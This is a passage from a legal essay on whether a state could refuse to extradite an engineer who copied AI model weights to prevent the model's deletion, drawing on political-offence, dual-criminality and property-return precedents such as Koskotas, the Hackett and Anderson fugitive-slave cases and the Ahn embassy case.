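If the requesting state avoids all this and charges theft, an American court would reject the engineer's claim because there is no uprising, which is the first condition of the incidence test. The 1st Circuit, in *George Koskotas v. James B. Roche* (1991), applied the test to a financial crime at the centre of a political crisis. George Koskotas, majority owner of the Bank of Crete, allegedly embezzled huge sums and passed them to Greek officials in return for favours. The scandal helped to bring down Prime Minister Andreas Papandreou.

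Koskotas fled to the United States and argued that Greece was in a violent "constitutional revolt" and that his alleged crimes were part of it. The judges saw an electoral conflict with allegations of corruption. They held that the exception had historically covered only efforts to change a political order by violence or to suppress violent opposition. They also found that Koskotas had claimed no political motive. The engineer has a political motive, but under this test that is not enough without a violent disturbance.

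An earlier case that the First Circuit cited is closer to the engineer's position. In *Escobedo v. United States* (1980), the accused had allegedly tried to kidnap a Cuban consul and exchange him for political prisoners in Cuba. The Fifth Circuit held that this was not a political offence because it was not part of a violent political disturbance. By the same reasoning, trying to free a model would not qualify either. The engineer's crime is far milder, but that does not help under the incidence test, because a peaceful taking is even further from an uprising.

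The older English cases lead to the same result. The engineer has hidden a model for its own good, much as Schtraks helped to hide his nephew. Even a national controversy did not make Schtraks an opponent of the Israeli state, so a dispute with an employer is unlikely to make the engineer an opponent of the requesting state. The claim would fail under *Cheng* for the same reason.

A French court that asked which right the crime injured would look at the company's secrets and find no political offence.

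The Swiss balancing test is more promising for the engineer, because the engineer hurt nobody, made no money and left the company with its original. But the company lost the secrecy of very expensive weights, and whoever gets the copy may misuse it. The engineer could probably also have gone to the press or campaigned for a change in the law, which the Yugoslav airline crew in *Kavić* could not do. A Swiss court would probably reject the claim, although the case would be close if the company was about to delete the only copies and no lawful complaint could have stopped it.

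All these results assume that the sheltering state's judges apply an established test. But the European Convention leaves the decision to that state, so a government that protects models by law could declare the offence political without applying one. It must still perform the treaty in good faith, and a claim that every theft of weights is political would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

### The government's agent

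If the sheltering state sent the taker, the taker's claim depends almost entirely on the charge. Espionage is a classic political offence, so an agent charged with it does not need a good cause. If the charge were theft, the same agent would fail the incidence test, again because there is no uprising. A Swiss court would also see less to excuse in an act done for a government's advantage than in one meant to prevent suffering. The exception may therefore protect a spy charged with espionage but not a sincere rescuer charged with theft.

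Economic espionage is the uncertain case. Congress put it in the criminal code's chapter on trade secrets, not the one on espionage, so a prosecutor can present it as theft with an aggravating feature. In 2018 Belgium extradited Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, to the United States on charges of economic espionage and trade-secret theft involving aviation companies. This is only one government's decision, but it is the closest precedent for a model-weight case charged as economic espionage.

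However, the Americans caught Xu in a third country. In the example case the agent is already home, and a rule against extraditing nationals may decide the request before anyone considers the political offence exception.

### What would change the answer

The engineer's claim would be much stronger if the weights came from a government laboratory. The state would then be the victim, and if the weights were classified, the engineer would probably face an espionage charge. The nearest precedent is the case of David Shayler, a former officer of the British security service MI5, who gave a newspaper secret information about the service in 1997 and moved to France. Britain requested his extradition under the Official Secrets Act. In November 1998 a Paris appeal court refused, ruling that the alleged offences were political. Some accounts say instead that the court found Britain's request politically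 motivated. That would be a weaker precedent for the engineer, because it would concern Britain's purpose rather than the nature of the offences.

Shayler said that he was exposing wrongdoing, but his case differed from an ordinary theft because the secrets belonged to the state. Someone who copied a model to save it could draw the same distinction if the model belonged to an intelligence agency, but not if it belonged to a private company, even if the model itself were identical.

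In June 2013 American prosecutors brought both kinds of charge against Edward Snowden, the contractor who gave journalists documents from the National Security Agency. They charged him with one count of theft of government property and two under the Espionage Act. No court has ruled on whether these charges are political for the purposes of extradition. Hong Kong let him leave, saying the American papers were incomplete, and Russia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, gave him asylum.

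A court that had received such a request could have surrendered him for the theft alone and relied on speciality to bar prosecution on the other counts. But where a treaty also protects connected offences, as the European Convention does, adding espionage to a theft charge could prevent extradition on both. This is an inference from the text, but it gives prosecutors another reason to leave espionage out.

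Taking weights from a private company would also look more political if the state had ordered the company to delete the model. The engineer would then be defying a public decision, which would help the engineer's case under *Cheng* and in France.

An organised campaign could have a similar effect. If hundreds of engineers copied models in protest against a new law declaring the models property, and published demands for its repeal, the offence would be part of a struggle over the state's law. A Swiss court or one using the older English cases might well call it political. An American court still would not, unless the campaign had turned into a violent uprising. In *Koskotas* the judges repeated the rule from *Quinn* that a cause also needs enough followers to create the "requisite amount of turmoil".

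### Defying a law about who counts

The best argument for the lone engineer is that, unlike an ordinary thief, the engineer denies that anyone can own what was taken. Whether a being is a person or property determines who can hold rights at all, which is one of the most basic questions a constitution can answer. If the requesting state has recently legislated that models are not persons, taking one to save it openly defies a political decision. People who helped slaves escape also broke property law, and few would now call their dispute with the slave states a private one.

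This is a good argument about what politics is, but a weak one about extradition law, because courts have usually required more than a political motive, as they did in *Meunier* and *Gatti*. If disputing a rule of property were enough, the exception would also cover someone who destroys embryos at a fertility clinic or takes animals from a laboratory because of a belief about their moral status.

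Two recent cases about animals don't settle the matter, because no court or government decided either one on the political offence exception. In one, the suspect, San Diego, allegedly set off three bombs in 2003 at two Californian companies because they had links to a firm that tested on animals. Nails surrounded one of the bombs, but nobody was hurt. His lawyers did not plead the exception in Westminster Magistrates' Court because Britain had abolished it, and in February 2026 the judge rejected all the arguments they did make. Nation.Cymru's *Extradition granted by judge for 'FBI most wanted' man* (2026) explains that the Home Secretary would make the next decision and that an appeal was possible.

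The anti-whaling activist Paul Watson avoided extradition to Japan. Police in Greenland arrested him in July 2024 because Japan wanted him for two alleged offences against a Japanese ship in Antarctica in 2010. No extradition treaty applied, but the Danish authorities considered the conditions in Greenland's extradition statute met. The Danish Ministry of Justice still refused the request that December, because it could not be sure Japan would deduct the months he had spent in detention from any sentence. It also cited the nature and age of the offences.

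The minister, Peter Hummelgaard, stressed that Denmark did not share the concerns some had raised about Japanese justice. A sheltering state that wanted to keep the engineer might likewise prefer to refuse on a narrow, uncontroversial ground, to avoid telling the other government that its law on AI is wrong.

A judge who wanted to accept the engineer's argument without protecting every activist would need to limit it. The judge could, for example, protect the taker only if the sheltering state's law recognises the being as a person. But then the result would depend on how that state's law treats the taking, which the dual criminality requirement already covers.

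### Punishing an opinion

The engineer can also argue that the requesting state is really punishing the engineer's belief that models have minds. This argument relies on the discrimination clause, which even someone accused of ordinary theft can invoke.

The belief would probably qualify as a political opinion. In the San Diego case, the judge accepted that British courts read "political" broadly. Lawyers for Amit Forlit, an Israeli whom the United States accuses of procuring the hacking of climate activists, argued in their *Defence Skeleton Argument* that the clause covers opinions that others merely attribute to the fugitive, and that politics need not be the prosecutor's only motive. An engineer who has publicly argued that nobody may own a model would not need such a broad reading of the clause.

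It would be hard to show that the opinion is the reason for the treatment. Under the British statute, the engineer would have to show either that the request was made to punish the opinion or that there is a serious possibility of worse treatment after surrender because of it. San Diego argued the second. His American experts said that the Trump administration was interfering in prosecutions and might make an example of him as a left-wing terrorist, but they conceded that there was no evidence of interference in his case. Grand juries had approved the charges in 2004 and 2024, before the administration took office, and the judge dismissed the rest as conjecture.

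Charging an ordinary crime also helps the requesting state here. The FBI had put San Diego on its list of most wanted terrorists, but a lawyer for the federal prison service could tell the British court that he was charged with destroying property, not terrorism. An American court would not consider an argument about the requesting state's motives. In *Koskotas*, the court rejected similar complaints about Greece under the rule of non-inquiry.

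To make a stronger case, the engineer would have to find people who took similar files for money and show that prosecutors treated them more leniently. In 2025 Ding's judge said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The remark concerned China rather than opinions, and the judge later upheld the theft convictions. Ding, who wanted to start a company, was sentenced to less than a year. If prosecutors sought ten years for an engineer who made no money and spoke about the rights of models, the difference would be better evidence than San Diego had. However, prosecutors usually recommend a sentence only after a conviction, and by then the engineer would already be in the requesting state.

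## Is there a crime at all if the sheltering state calls the taking a rescue?

Even if the offence is not political, the engineer can argue that it is not a crime in the sheltering state. The requirement that conduct be a crime in both states, known as dual criminality, may protect the engineer better than the political offence exception does. It does not require an uprising, and it still applies in Britain, where Parliament abolished the exception. In American courts, the side seeking extradition must establish dual criminality, whereas Al-Nouri had to prove that his alleged offence was political. Judges can also apply the requirement without ruling on the other country's politics.

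A law that protects AI models does not necessarily make it lawful to take one. In the example case, the sheltering state forbids people to delete or trade models. Most countries also forbid cruelty to children, but a stranger who breaks into a house and takes a mistreated child may still commit a crime, because the law generally leaves such rescues to the authorities. The engineer therefore needs the sheltering state's law to permit the taking itself.

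### Acts, not names

Article 2(2) of the United Nations Model Treaty sets out the rule that courts compare conduct, not the names of offences. The offences need not have the same elements, because the court considers everything the person allegedly did. A sheltering state with no law on trade secrets could still surrender the engineer if it punishes unauthorised copying of data with up to two years in prison.

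The same rule weakens the engineer's argument, because "rescue" is also only a name. A statute that declares models to be minds but leaves the computer-crime laws unchanged would not help. To defeat the request completely, the sheltering state's law must either exempt the taking from every offence it could amount to, including theft, computer intrusion and misuse of trade secrets, or treat it as an offence too minor for extradition.

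Treating the model as a person could make the engineer's position worse. If a model has a will, taking it without its consent looks like abduction. An act that is theft in one country and abduction in the other could satisfy the conduct test. The engineer would then want evidence that the model had asked to leave. The abduction would be unusual because the original never left the company's servers. No court has considered a similar case.

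The date of the sheltering state's law could also decide the case. In the *Pinochet* case in 1999, the House of Lords held that the conduct must have been a crime in Britain when it took place, not only when the request arrived. Under that rule, a law passed after the taking would not help the engineer. Australia's extradition statute instead applies the law as it stood when the request arrived, so a law passed between the taking and the request could still help.

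### How much foreign law comes along?

The court has to imagine that the taking happened in the sheltering state. If that state's statute says nobody can own a model, and took effect early enough to apply, the result depends on what the court carries over from the requesting state into the imagined case.

If the court carries over only the physical acts, the engineer copied a file that the company could not own under local law, so there was no theft. If the court also carries over the company's ownership as a fact about the case, the engineer took someone else's property, which is theft almost everywhere.

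Courts routinely accept ownership established under foreign law without discussing it. If a thief brings in a painting that the victim inherited abroad, judges do not ask whether the victim would have inherited it under their own law of wills. The Canadian judge Lyman Duff stated the principle in *Re Collins (No. 3)* (1905), about a man wanted in California for perjury. Perjury requires a lawful oath, and only Californian law could determine whether this oath was lawful. Duff held that a court imagining the accused in Canada must "transplant his environment", including the foreign laws that fix people's powers and rights, and leave out only the foreign definition of the crime.

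This approach favours the requesting state, because its law gave the company rights over the weights. The engineer can reply that "nobody can own a mind" is part of the sheltering state's definition of theft, which still applies under Duff's approach. Both are plausible readings of his principle, which he did not design for a case where one state denies that such property can exist.

The Model Treaty settles the point only for taxes. Under Article 2(3), a state may not refuse extradition for a tax offence merely because it does not levy the same kind of tax. The requesting state could cite this as an example of a general principle that differences in background law do not matter. The engineer's lawyers would argue that the drafters wrote an express rule for taxes, but no such rule for disputed kinds of property, because the ordinary comparison might have led to a refusal in tax cases.

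### Nelson Hackett's horse and watch

Canadian officials and judges faced a similar choice in the 19th century, when American slaveholders asked for the return of people who had escaped. The comparison is only of legal structure, since in both disputes one state rejects a property claim that the other enforces. It does not equate AI systems with enslaved people.

In July 1841 Nelson Hackett, enslaved in Fayetteville, Arkansas, rode away on a stolen horse. About six weeks later he crossed into Upper Canada, now southern Ontario, which did not recognise slavery. His owner, the merchant Alfred Wallace, could not reclaim him as a slave there, so he accused Hackett of stealing the horse, a saddle, a coat and a gold watch. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Hackett, Nelson*, a justice of the peace assured the governor that the charge was not a pretext for recovering a slave.

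The new governor, Sir Charles Bagot, authorised the surrender in January 1842, although no extradition treaty was in force. Guards took Hackett across the Detroit River by night, bound and gagged. American abolitionists had hoped to build a campaign on his case but gave up, mainly because they could defend taking the horse, but not the watch, as a means of escape. The British government approved Bagot's decision on similar grounds.

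Another man who had escaped from Wallace later said that Hackett never stood trial in Arkansas. Wallace had him flogged repeatedly, the first time in front of the other slaves, and then sold him into Texas. It was rumoured that the pursuit had cost about $1,500, more than Hackett's market price, and that Wallace mainly wanted to show others that Canada was not safe.

In August 1842 the United States and Britain signed the Webster-Ashburton Treaty, whose Article X covered extradition. Abolitionists wanted it to exclude people fleeing slavery, but Lord Ashburton, the British negotiator, told them that the American Senate would never have ratified such a treaty. The Nelson Hackett Project's *Hackett and the Webster-Ashburton Treaty* records that the foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, then promised the House of Lords that Britain would never return a fugitive for stealing something "necessary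 for his flight", such as a horse or a boat. This was the same distinction as in Hackett's case. The promise was a statement of British policy and not a term of the treaty. The House of Commons voted 59 to 25 against writing an exclusion for fugitive slaves into law.

Strictly, Article X did not cover Hackett's offence. It listed seven crimes, including murder, arson and robbery, but not simple theft, and robbery normally requires force or threats. Aberdeen's assurance still mattered because an angry owner could easily describe a theft as a robbery.

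### What else was in the engineer's luggage?

If the sheltering state accepts that the engineer rescued a mind, the weights correspond to Hackett himself. The horse corresponds to whatever the engineer needed to get the model out, such as the company's storage drive or the key to decrypt the file. The relatively short program needed to run the model probably belongs with the drive and the key, although that would be harder to argue if the engineer could easily have written a replacement.

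Taking chips is harder to justify, because Aberdeen's assurance covered only what a fugitive needed for the flight, and a file can cross a border without specialised chips. The engineer might say the model needs them to survive, since a large model cannot run without many of them. But if the engineer shipped a crate of the company's processors abroad, a court using Aberdeen's distinction would probably treat that as ordinary theft, even if the sheltering state had no other way to run the model.

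Customer data is the clearest equivalent of the gold watch. The model does not need the company's client list, and a law on AI minds does not remove the clients' interests. The same goes for unrelated trade secrets, such as chip designs or plans for the next model. Notes on how the company trained and maintained this model are a harder case, because whoever looks after it might need them. They are also valuable to a competitor, so the court would want to know who received them.

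The engineer's later conduct also matters, because one copy in a safe place is enough to save a model from deletion. Selling a second copy to another company would be very hard to call a rescue, and would probably break the sheltering state's own ban on trading models. A government's agent has the same problem if the ministry that received the weights immediately used them for its own work.

The sheltering state could therefore extradite the engineer for taking the customer data but refuse to do so for taking the weights. Article 2(4) of the Model Treaty allows a state to add lesser offences to an extradition only if both states punish each of them, so the requesting state could not add the weights charge to the data charge. The rule of speciality would then bar the requesting state from trying the engineer for taking the weights.

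Hackett's fate shows the risk of a partial surrender. The abolitionist Charles Stuart asked whether a man returned for theft would be free to go back to Canada after serving his sentence, and thought the answer was obviously no. The rule of speciality is meant to prevent this today, but under the Model Treaty an engineer who is free to leave loses this protection if he stays longer than 30 or 45 days. The rule also gives him no protection if the requesting government ignores it.

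The requesting state would have good reason to look for a lesser theft to charge alongside the taking of the weights. American slaveholders even accused people who had escaped of stealing the clothes they wore or the chains that bound them, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *John Anderson Extradition Case*. For an engineer, the equivalent might be a company laptop or an access badge. These items are usually worth too little to support extradition on their own, but prosecutors could add them to show that the engineer was a thief in every respect.

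### John Anderson and the law of Missouri

Hackett's case concerned things that he took with him. In John Anderson's case, the alleged crime itself depended on the law of slavery.

Anderson escaped from slavery in Missouri in 1853. A farmer named Seneca Diggs found him without a pass and tried to seize him. Missouri law allowed anyone to apprehend a suspected runaway, and it treated any slave found more than twenty miles from home as a runaway. Anderson stabbed Diggs during the pursuit, and Diggs later died. Anderson reached Canada, where the governor general refused a request for his extradition in 1854. He lived there until magistrates in Brantford jailed him in 1860 on an accusation of killing Diggs.

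By then Article X was in force. It required each country to hand over people charged with murder, but only on evidence that would justify committing them for trial under the law of the place where they were found, "if the crime or offence had there been committed". This is an early version of the exercise described above, but the article does not specify how much of Missouri's law to carry over when imagining that the crime was committed in the other country.

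Anderson's lawyers argued that the act had to be a crime in Canada as well, and that Canadian law let a man use even deadly force against someone dragging him into slavery. *The Anderson Fugitive Case* (Landon, 1922) reports that counsel for the Crown admitted the act would not have been murder if Anderson had done it in Canada. They answered that only the law of the place where he had done it mattered.

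On 15 December 1860 the Court of Queen's Bench in Toronto ruled against Anderson by two votes to one. Chief Justice John Beverley Robinson joined the majority very reluctantly. He held that judges had to apply the treaty and could not act on "considerations of policy or even of compassion", as quoted by Riddell in *Anderson's Case*. Justice Robert Burns detested slavery but felt bound to agree. Their result depends on imagining the events in Canada and assuming that Diggs had the same legal authority there as in Missouri. With that authority, Diggs was making a lawful arrest, and killing someone for doing so could be murder in Canada too.

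Justice Archibald McLean refused to apply Missouri's slavery law, saying he could never feel bound to recognise as law an enactment that turned human beings into chattels. Without that enactment, Diggs was an attacker and Anderson had defended himself. McLean asked how a Canadian court could treat a killing as murder because of Missouri's slavery law when "precisely the same act" would be justifiable in Canada.

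The majority followed the usual method more closely, but McLean had the better answer for a case like this. If judges always apply the requesting state's law on who may own or seize whom, the requirement that the conduct be criminal in both states protects nobody from the laws that the sheltering state most objects to. McLean's approach does need a limit, because courts could not extradite many thieves if they rejected every foreign property rule that differed from their own. A workable limit would be to reject foreign ownership only when the sheltering state denies that anyone can own such a thing, and to accept the foreign owner's title when the two states differ only on who owns it.

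Anderson's case left the question open. His lawyers went to another Toronto court, the Court of Common Pleas, which freed him on 16 February 1861 because the magistrates' warrant was defective. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Anderson, John*, the warrant accused him of killing Diggs "wilfully, maliciously and feloniously" but did not charge murder. Chief Justice William Henry Draper did not want to declare that four million enslaved people could kill to escape, or to hold that Britain had promised to surrender a fugitive slave, and he was openly glad that the defect spared him the choice.

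A modern court would probably never reach McLean's argument in a case like Anderson's, because human rights law and the discrimination clause would most likely prevent his surrender to a state that would try him under the law of slavery. The engineer cannot easily rely on these protections, because the requesting state would probably offer a fair trial and a normal prison. That leaves the disagreement about property as the main issue.

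Officials in Anderson's time also had to find out what kind of case they had. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, the American request described Anderson as a "man of colour" and did not mention that he had been enslaved, so the British government at first thought he was a free man accused of murder. Colonial officials in the Bahamas had been more careful with a request from Florida some years earlier. The Nelson Hackett Project recounts that they refused to rely on a murder indictment alone, because what counted as murder in Florida might not under British law.

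A request to extradite the engineer might likewise describe the weights only as "confidential computer files". That would be accurate, but the sheltering state could not tell from it whether its law on AI minds applied. Article 8 of the Model Treaty lets the state ask for more information before it decides.

### Christopher Ahn and the embassy in Madrid

A recent American case raised the same question about moving the facts. On 22 February 2019 members of Free Joseon, a group opposed to North Korea's ruling family, entered the North Korean embassy in Madrid. They left after about four and a half hours with computer drives and a phone, which they gave to the FBI. Christopher Ahn, a former US Marine, admits taking part but says that people at the embassy wanted to defect and had asked the group to stage a kidnapping so that North Korea would not punish their relatives. Spain asked the United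 States to extradite him for six offences, including breaking and entering, illegal restraint and robbery.

Magistrate Judge Jean Rosenbluth refused the robbery charge because the Spanish offence required a taking "for profit" and nobody had shown that the group wanted money. In May 2022 she found Ahn extraditable on four other charges, although she wrote that she did not think this was the right result. In a footnote on transposing the facts, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Reluctant Certification of Extraditability* (2022) notes that in one sense Ahn's alleged crimes could never have happened in the United States, because North Korea has no embassy there. Whether that mattered depended on how broadly the offence was defined. Spain had not tied its charges to an embassy, and Ahn had not raised the point, so Rosenbluth treated them as crimes that could take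 place in America.

Rosenbluth also held that an extradition court may not consider affirmative defences, which excuse someone who has otherwise committed a crime. The wording of the sheltering state's law therefore matters. If it provides that nobody can own a model, theft lacks one of its elements, and a court can take that into account. If it merely gives rescuers a defence, a court that followed the American rule would leave that defence for trial in the requesting state, where it does not exist.

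Fernando Aenlle-Rocha, the district judge who reviewed the case, returned to the footnote. In the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order to Show Cause* (2023), he asked whether Ahn's conduct was a crime under American law, given that the United States and North Korea had never made peace. He raised the question for both accounts of Ahn's motive, helping defectors and taking information.

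On 31 March 2026 Aenlle-Rocha blocked the extradition on four grounds, including dual criminality. The American government, acting for Spain, had argued that laws against assault and false imprisonment protect people of every nationality. He replied that it had cited no similar prosecution and no authority for applying those laws to acts against the officials or property of a hostile power such as North Korea. The government also relied on federal statutes that protect diplomats. He found that it had not shown them to be similar enough to Spain's charges, which were for general crimes and not attacks on diplomats. He limited his ruling to the facts of the case and based it on the government's failure to prove its point.

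Whale Hunting's *A Judge Finally Said No* (2026), by a journalist sympathetic to Ahn, presents the dual criminality ruling as able to stand alone if an appeal court rejects the other grounds. That seems optimistic, because the precedents on enemy aliens that Ahn's lawyers cited mainly concerned wartime seizure of property and the right to sue, not violence. Taken far enough, the reasoning would make it doubtful that assaulting a North Korean visitor in Los Angeles is a crime.

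The judge's method still helps the engineer. Aenlle-Rocha imagined the acts taking place in America, and he also considered how American law and policy treated the people and property the group had targeted. A judge in the sheltering state could do the same with the weights. That judge would have firmer support, because the sheltering state would have a statute on AI minds, whereas no American statute permits people to restrain North Korean officials.

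Another part of his ruling suggests a simpler argument. He found no probable cause for the charges, partly because Rosenbluth should have considered Ahn's explanation that the embassy staff had asked for the staged kidnapping. If they had agreed to it, the restraint and the threats would not have been crimes in either country. The engineer could produce records in which the model asked to leave. But this argument works only if the court accepts that a model can consent, and the company would answer that a model can be prompted to ask for almost anything.

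Bird Marella (2026), one of the firms that represented Ahn, says the decision was also the first in which a federal court refused extradition on humanitarian grounds. The FBI had warned Ahn that North Korea wanted to kill him. That threat may have made the judge more willing to accept the other arguments, and the engineer will not face anything comparable.

Aenlle-Rocha suspended his order for 35 days so the government could appeal. Published accounts do not make clear whether it did, and in April 2026 Spain had not withdrawn its case. For now the ruling is best treated as one trial judge's view, which other courts need not follow.

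In the example case, the result would probably depend on how explicit the sheltering state's statute is. If it provides that nobody can own a model and that taking one to prevent its deletion is not an offence, judges there would most likely refuse to surrender an engineer who took only the weights. A Spanish court put its own country's policy first in 2013 when it refused to extradite Hervé Falciani, who had taken client files from HSBC's Swiss private bank. If the statute only bans deletion and trade, the usual methods favour the requesting state, and the engineer would probably lose on the computer charges even if the theft charge failed.

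The embassy got its devices back long before the courts finished with Ahn's case. In 2019 the FBI returned them to the Spanish court investigating the raid, which gave them to the embassy without reviewing their contents, according to a Spanish judicial source quoted in Voice of America's *Source* (2019). It was not known how the material had been handled in the United States, so North Korea could recover its drives without learning whether anyone had copied them.

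## If the person is not surrendered, must the weights still be returned?

The political offence exception protects people accused of offences, not what they took, so a sheltering state that refuses to surrender the engineer as a political offender has not yet decided anything about the weights. The refusal can still affect them indirectly, because the duty to hand over property under an extradition treaty normally depends on the extradition going ahead, and some mutual legal assistance treaties have their own political offence clauses.

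The return of the North Korean embassy's drives shows that property can be returned before the courts decide whether to surrender the person. But the requesting state in the example case would want a rule that obliges the other government to return the weights. None of the main treaties clearly contains such a rule for cases where the engineer is not surrendered, although several would allow a government to return the weights voluntarily.

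### Property that follows the person

Extradition treaties provide for handing over stolen property along with the prisoner, because the trial court needs the evidence and the victim wants the goods back. Article 20 of the European Convention on Extradition, which appears with commentary in the Council of Europe's *Extradition European standards* (2006), obliges the requested state to seize and hand over certain property if the other state asks. This covers anything that may be needed as evidence, and anything the person acquired through the offence, whether the police find it at the arrest or later. A copy of the weights could fall into both categories, if weights count as property.

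The first paragraph of Article 20 does not cover refusals of extradition, but the second strongly suggests that a state that refuses need not deliver the property. It requires delivery "even if extradition, having been agreed to, cannot be carried out" because the person has died or escaped. That paragraph would be unnecessary if the state always had to deliver the property. Article 13 of the United Nations Model Treaty explicitly requires surrender of the property only "if extradition is granted".

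The requesting state therefore cannot use this route to recover the weights if extradition is refused on political grounds, because the conduct is not a crime in the sheltering state, or because the taker is one of that state's nationals. This follows directly from the text of the Model Treaty, but it is an inference from the wording of the European Convention.

If the sheltering state agrees to extradite the engineer and the engineer then disappears, the European Convention still requires it to hand over the property. Under the Model Treaty, the state "may" hand it over but doesn't have to, whatever prevented the surrender. The European duty depends on the state having agreed to extradite, so a government that wanted to keep the weights would do better to refuse extradition than to approve it and let the engineer escape.

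An engineer who accepts extradition, perhaps to get the trial over with, also gives the requesting state a claim to the weights. An engineer who wants to protect the model can avoid this by flying home before a decision, because the claim arises only if extradition is granted.

The question is harder if the engineer is surrendered for taking the customer data but not for taking the weights. The engineer did not obtain the weights through the data theft, so the duty to return what the offender gained from that offence should not cover them. Prosecutors might still request the weights as evidence, for instance to show that the engineer copied everything in one session. Neither treaty deals with this. A court that had refused to treat the taking of the weights as extraditable would probably be unwilling to send them as evidence.

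Even when extradition goes ahead, Article 20 applies only "in so far as its law permits", so the duty depends on the sheltering state's own law, although a government normally cannot use its own law to excuse a treaty breach. If that state forbids anyone to send a protected model abroad, it can surrender the engineer, keep the weights and still comply with Article 20. The Model Treaty has the same limit.

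The phrase also causes a practical problem. The Council of Europe commentary notes that in some countries an extradition request alone is not enough to authorise a search and seizure, and advises sending a request for mutual legal assistance with it. A requesting state that did not send one could win the extradition case but find that nobody had secured the file.

### Could the model be a third party?

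Both texts also protect other people's rights in the property. If a thief sells a stolen car to an unsuspecting buyer in a country whose law then makes the buyer the owner, the extradition treaty does not cancel the buyer's right. A lawyer for the sheltering state might argue that the model is also a third party, with a right under local law not to be deleted or traded.

The argument has a logical problem, because these clauses protect someone's rights in a thing, and here the someone and the thing are the same. If the weights are only a thing, they hold no rights, and if they are, or contain, a person, they are not property and the article does not apply to them. The sheltering state would do better to argue the second point directly. It could also give legal title to the file to a guardian, who would then be an ordinary third party. But that title would not much resemble an honest buyer's,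 because the state would have created it after the theft for someone who paid nothing and knew where the file came from.

Even if the argument worked, it would give the model little protection under the European Convention. Article 20(4) requires the property to be returned free of charge as soon as possible after the trial, but does not let third parties stop the handover. Return after the trial is adequate for a car, but a company that wanted to retrain or erase the model could do so before the trial ended, unless the requesting state's court denied it access to the file. The Model Treaty gives more protection because it makes the surrender itself "subject to the rights of third parties".

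The European text also preserves any rights the requested state has acquired in the property. A government whose own agent took the weights might try to rely on this. It would have to explain how a state can acquire a right by sending someone to steal, and its duty to perform the treaty in good faith would make that position very hard to defend.

### Asking for the weights as evidence

The requesting state can also ask for mutual legal assistance, whether or not it gets the engineer. The basic treaty in Europe is the Council of Europe's 1959 *European Convention on Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters*, which is in force. Its political offence clause is weaker than the extradition convention's, because Article 2 allows a state to refuse help with a political offence but does not require it to. The sheltering state could therefore call the theft political, refuse to surrender the engineer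 and still lawfully send the weights.

The 1959 text allowed a state to refuse help with both political and tax offences. In 1978 the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the European Convention on Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* stopped its parties from refusing solely because an offence was a tax offence, but it did not restrict refusals for political offences.

Article 2 also lets a state refuse a request that it thinks likely to prejudice its sovereignty, security, *ordre public* (roughly, the basic principles of its legal order) or other essential interests. A government whose parliament has declared AI models to be minds could say that sending one back to be deleted offends those principles. This second ground would suit the sheltering state better, because the state would not have to call the engineer's act political or criticise the requesting state's courts.

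The International Court of Justice considered a clause of this kind in *Djibouti v. France* (2008). France had refused to send Djibouti its file on the death of a French judge, Bernard Borrel, because the file contained secret intelligence notes. The court accepted that a state has wide discretion over its essential interests, provided it acts in good faith. France lost on one point because its letter of refusal did not give reasons, which the treaty between the two countries required. The 1959 convention also requires reasons. A sheltering state could meet that requirement by citing its law on AI minds, but its good faith could be doubted if its own ministries were using the model for other purposes.

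Dual criminality may be the engineer's best defence against extradition, but it offers less protection against a demand for the weights. The 1959 convention does not generally require the conduct to be a crime in both states. Article 5 lets a party make search and seizure conditional on dual criminality, on the offence being extraditable, or on consistency with its own law, but only if it declared the condition when it signed or ratified. If the sheltering state made no such declaration, its courts could have to refuse to extradite the engineer yet have no similar ground for refusing to seize the weights. The state would then have to rely on Article 2.

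The convention is in any case poorly suited to recovering stolen property permanently. Under Article 3, the requested state transmits articles, records and documents for use as evidence. Under Article 6, the requesting state must return property and original documents as soon as possible, unless the requested state waives their return. If the weights were handed over under these articles, the sheltering state, as the requested state, would be entitled to have them back.

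The requesting state probably doesn't need the whole file as evidence, either. The company still has the original, but prosecutors lack proof that the engineer's copy matches it. A technician can prove that with a hash, a short number that a standard calculation produces from a file. Identical files give the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a different one. The sheltering state could calculate the hash of the engineer's copy, certify it and send it to the requesting state. If someone had converted the file to another format or trained the model further, the hashes would no longer match, and experts from both countries would have to compare the weights directly, which they could do in the sheltering state.

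No court has ruled that a hash would satisfy such a request for a model. But a government that offered one could credibly deny obstructing a criminal case, and if the requesting state still insisted on the file, it would have to admit that it wanted it for some other reason.

### Asking for stolen articles

The requesting state's real purpose is restitution, which the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the European Convention on Mutual Assistance* (2001, in force since 2004) provides for. Under Article 12, the requested state "may" place articles obtained by criminal means at the requesting state's disposal so that they can go back to their rightful owners. It may also waive the rule that evidence must be returned. The protocol does not mention the thief's extradition, so a state could use it to return the weights without surrendering the engineer.

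The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Second Additional Protocol* (2001) explains that Article 12 covers both tangible and intangible property, so the sheltering state could not refuse to return the weights merely because a file is not a physical object. But the report also explains that the article permits a return and does not require one, and that the drafters meant it for cases in which nobody disputes who the rightful owner is.

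In the example case the dispute goes further, because the sheltering state denies that anyone can own the weights. The company might answer that there is no rival claimant, and that the drafters were thinking of two people who both say a painting is theirs. That reading is possible, and the condition appears only in the explanatory report, which is, by its own terms, an aid to understanding and not an authoritative interpretation. But winning this argument would gain the company little, because the sheltering state could still decline to return the weights.

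This makes Article 12 most useful when a state later changes its position. A new government that wanted to get rid of the problem, as Hungary's did with Ziobro, could return the weights without reopening the engineer's case, if its domestic law on AI minds allowed it.

### The cybercrime treaties

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, has no article on returning stolen data to an owner. It has been in force since 2004, and the United States is a party. The convention's main purpose in this area is to let investigators obtain electronic evidence. Article 25, as reproduced in a United Nations negotiating paper, requires parties to help each other as widely as possible with investigations and with collecting electronic evidence.

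The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime leaves the political offence exception in place. Extradition remains subject to the grounds for refusal in the requested state's law and treaties. If the two states have no other mutual assistance treaty, Article 27 lets the requested state refuse assistance when it considers the offence political or connected with a political offence. If they have one, that treaty's grounds for refusal normally apply.

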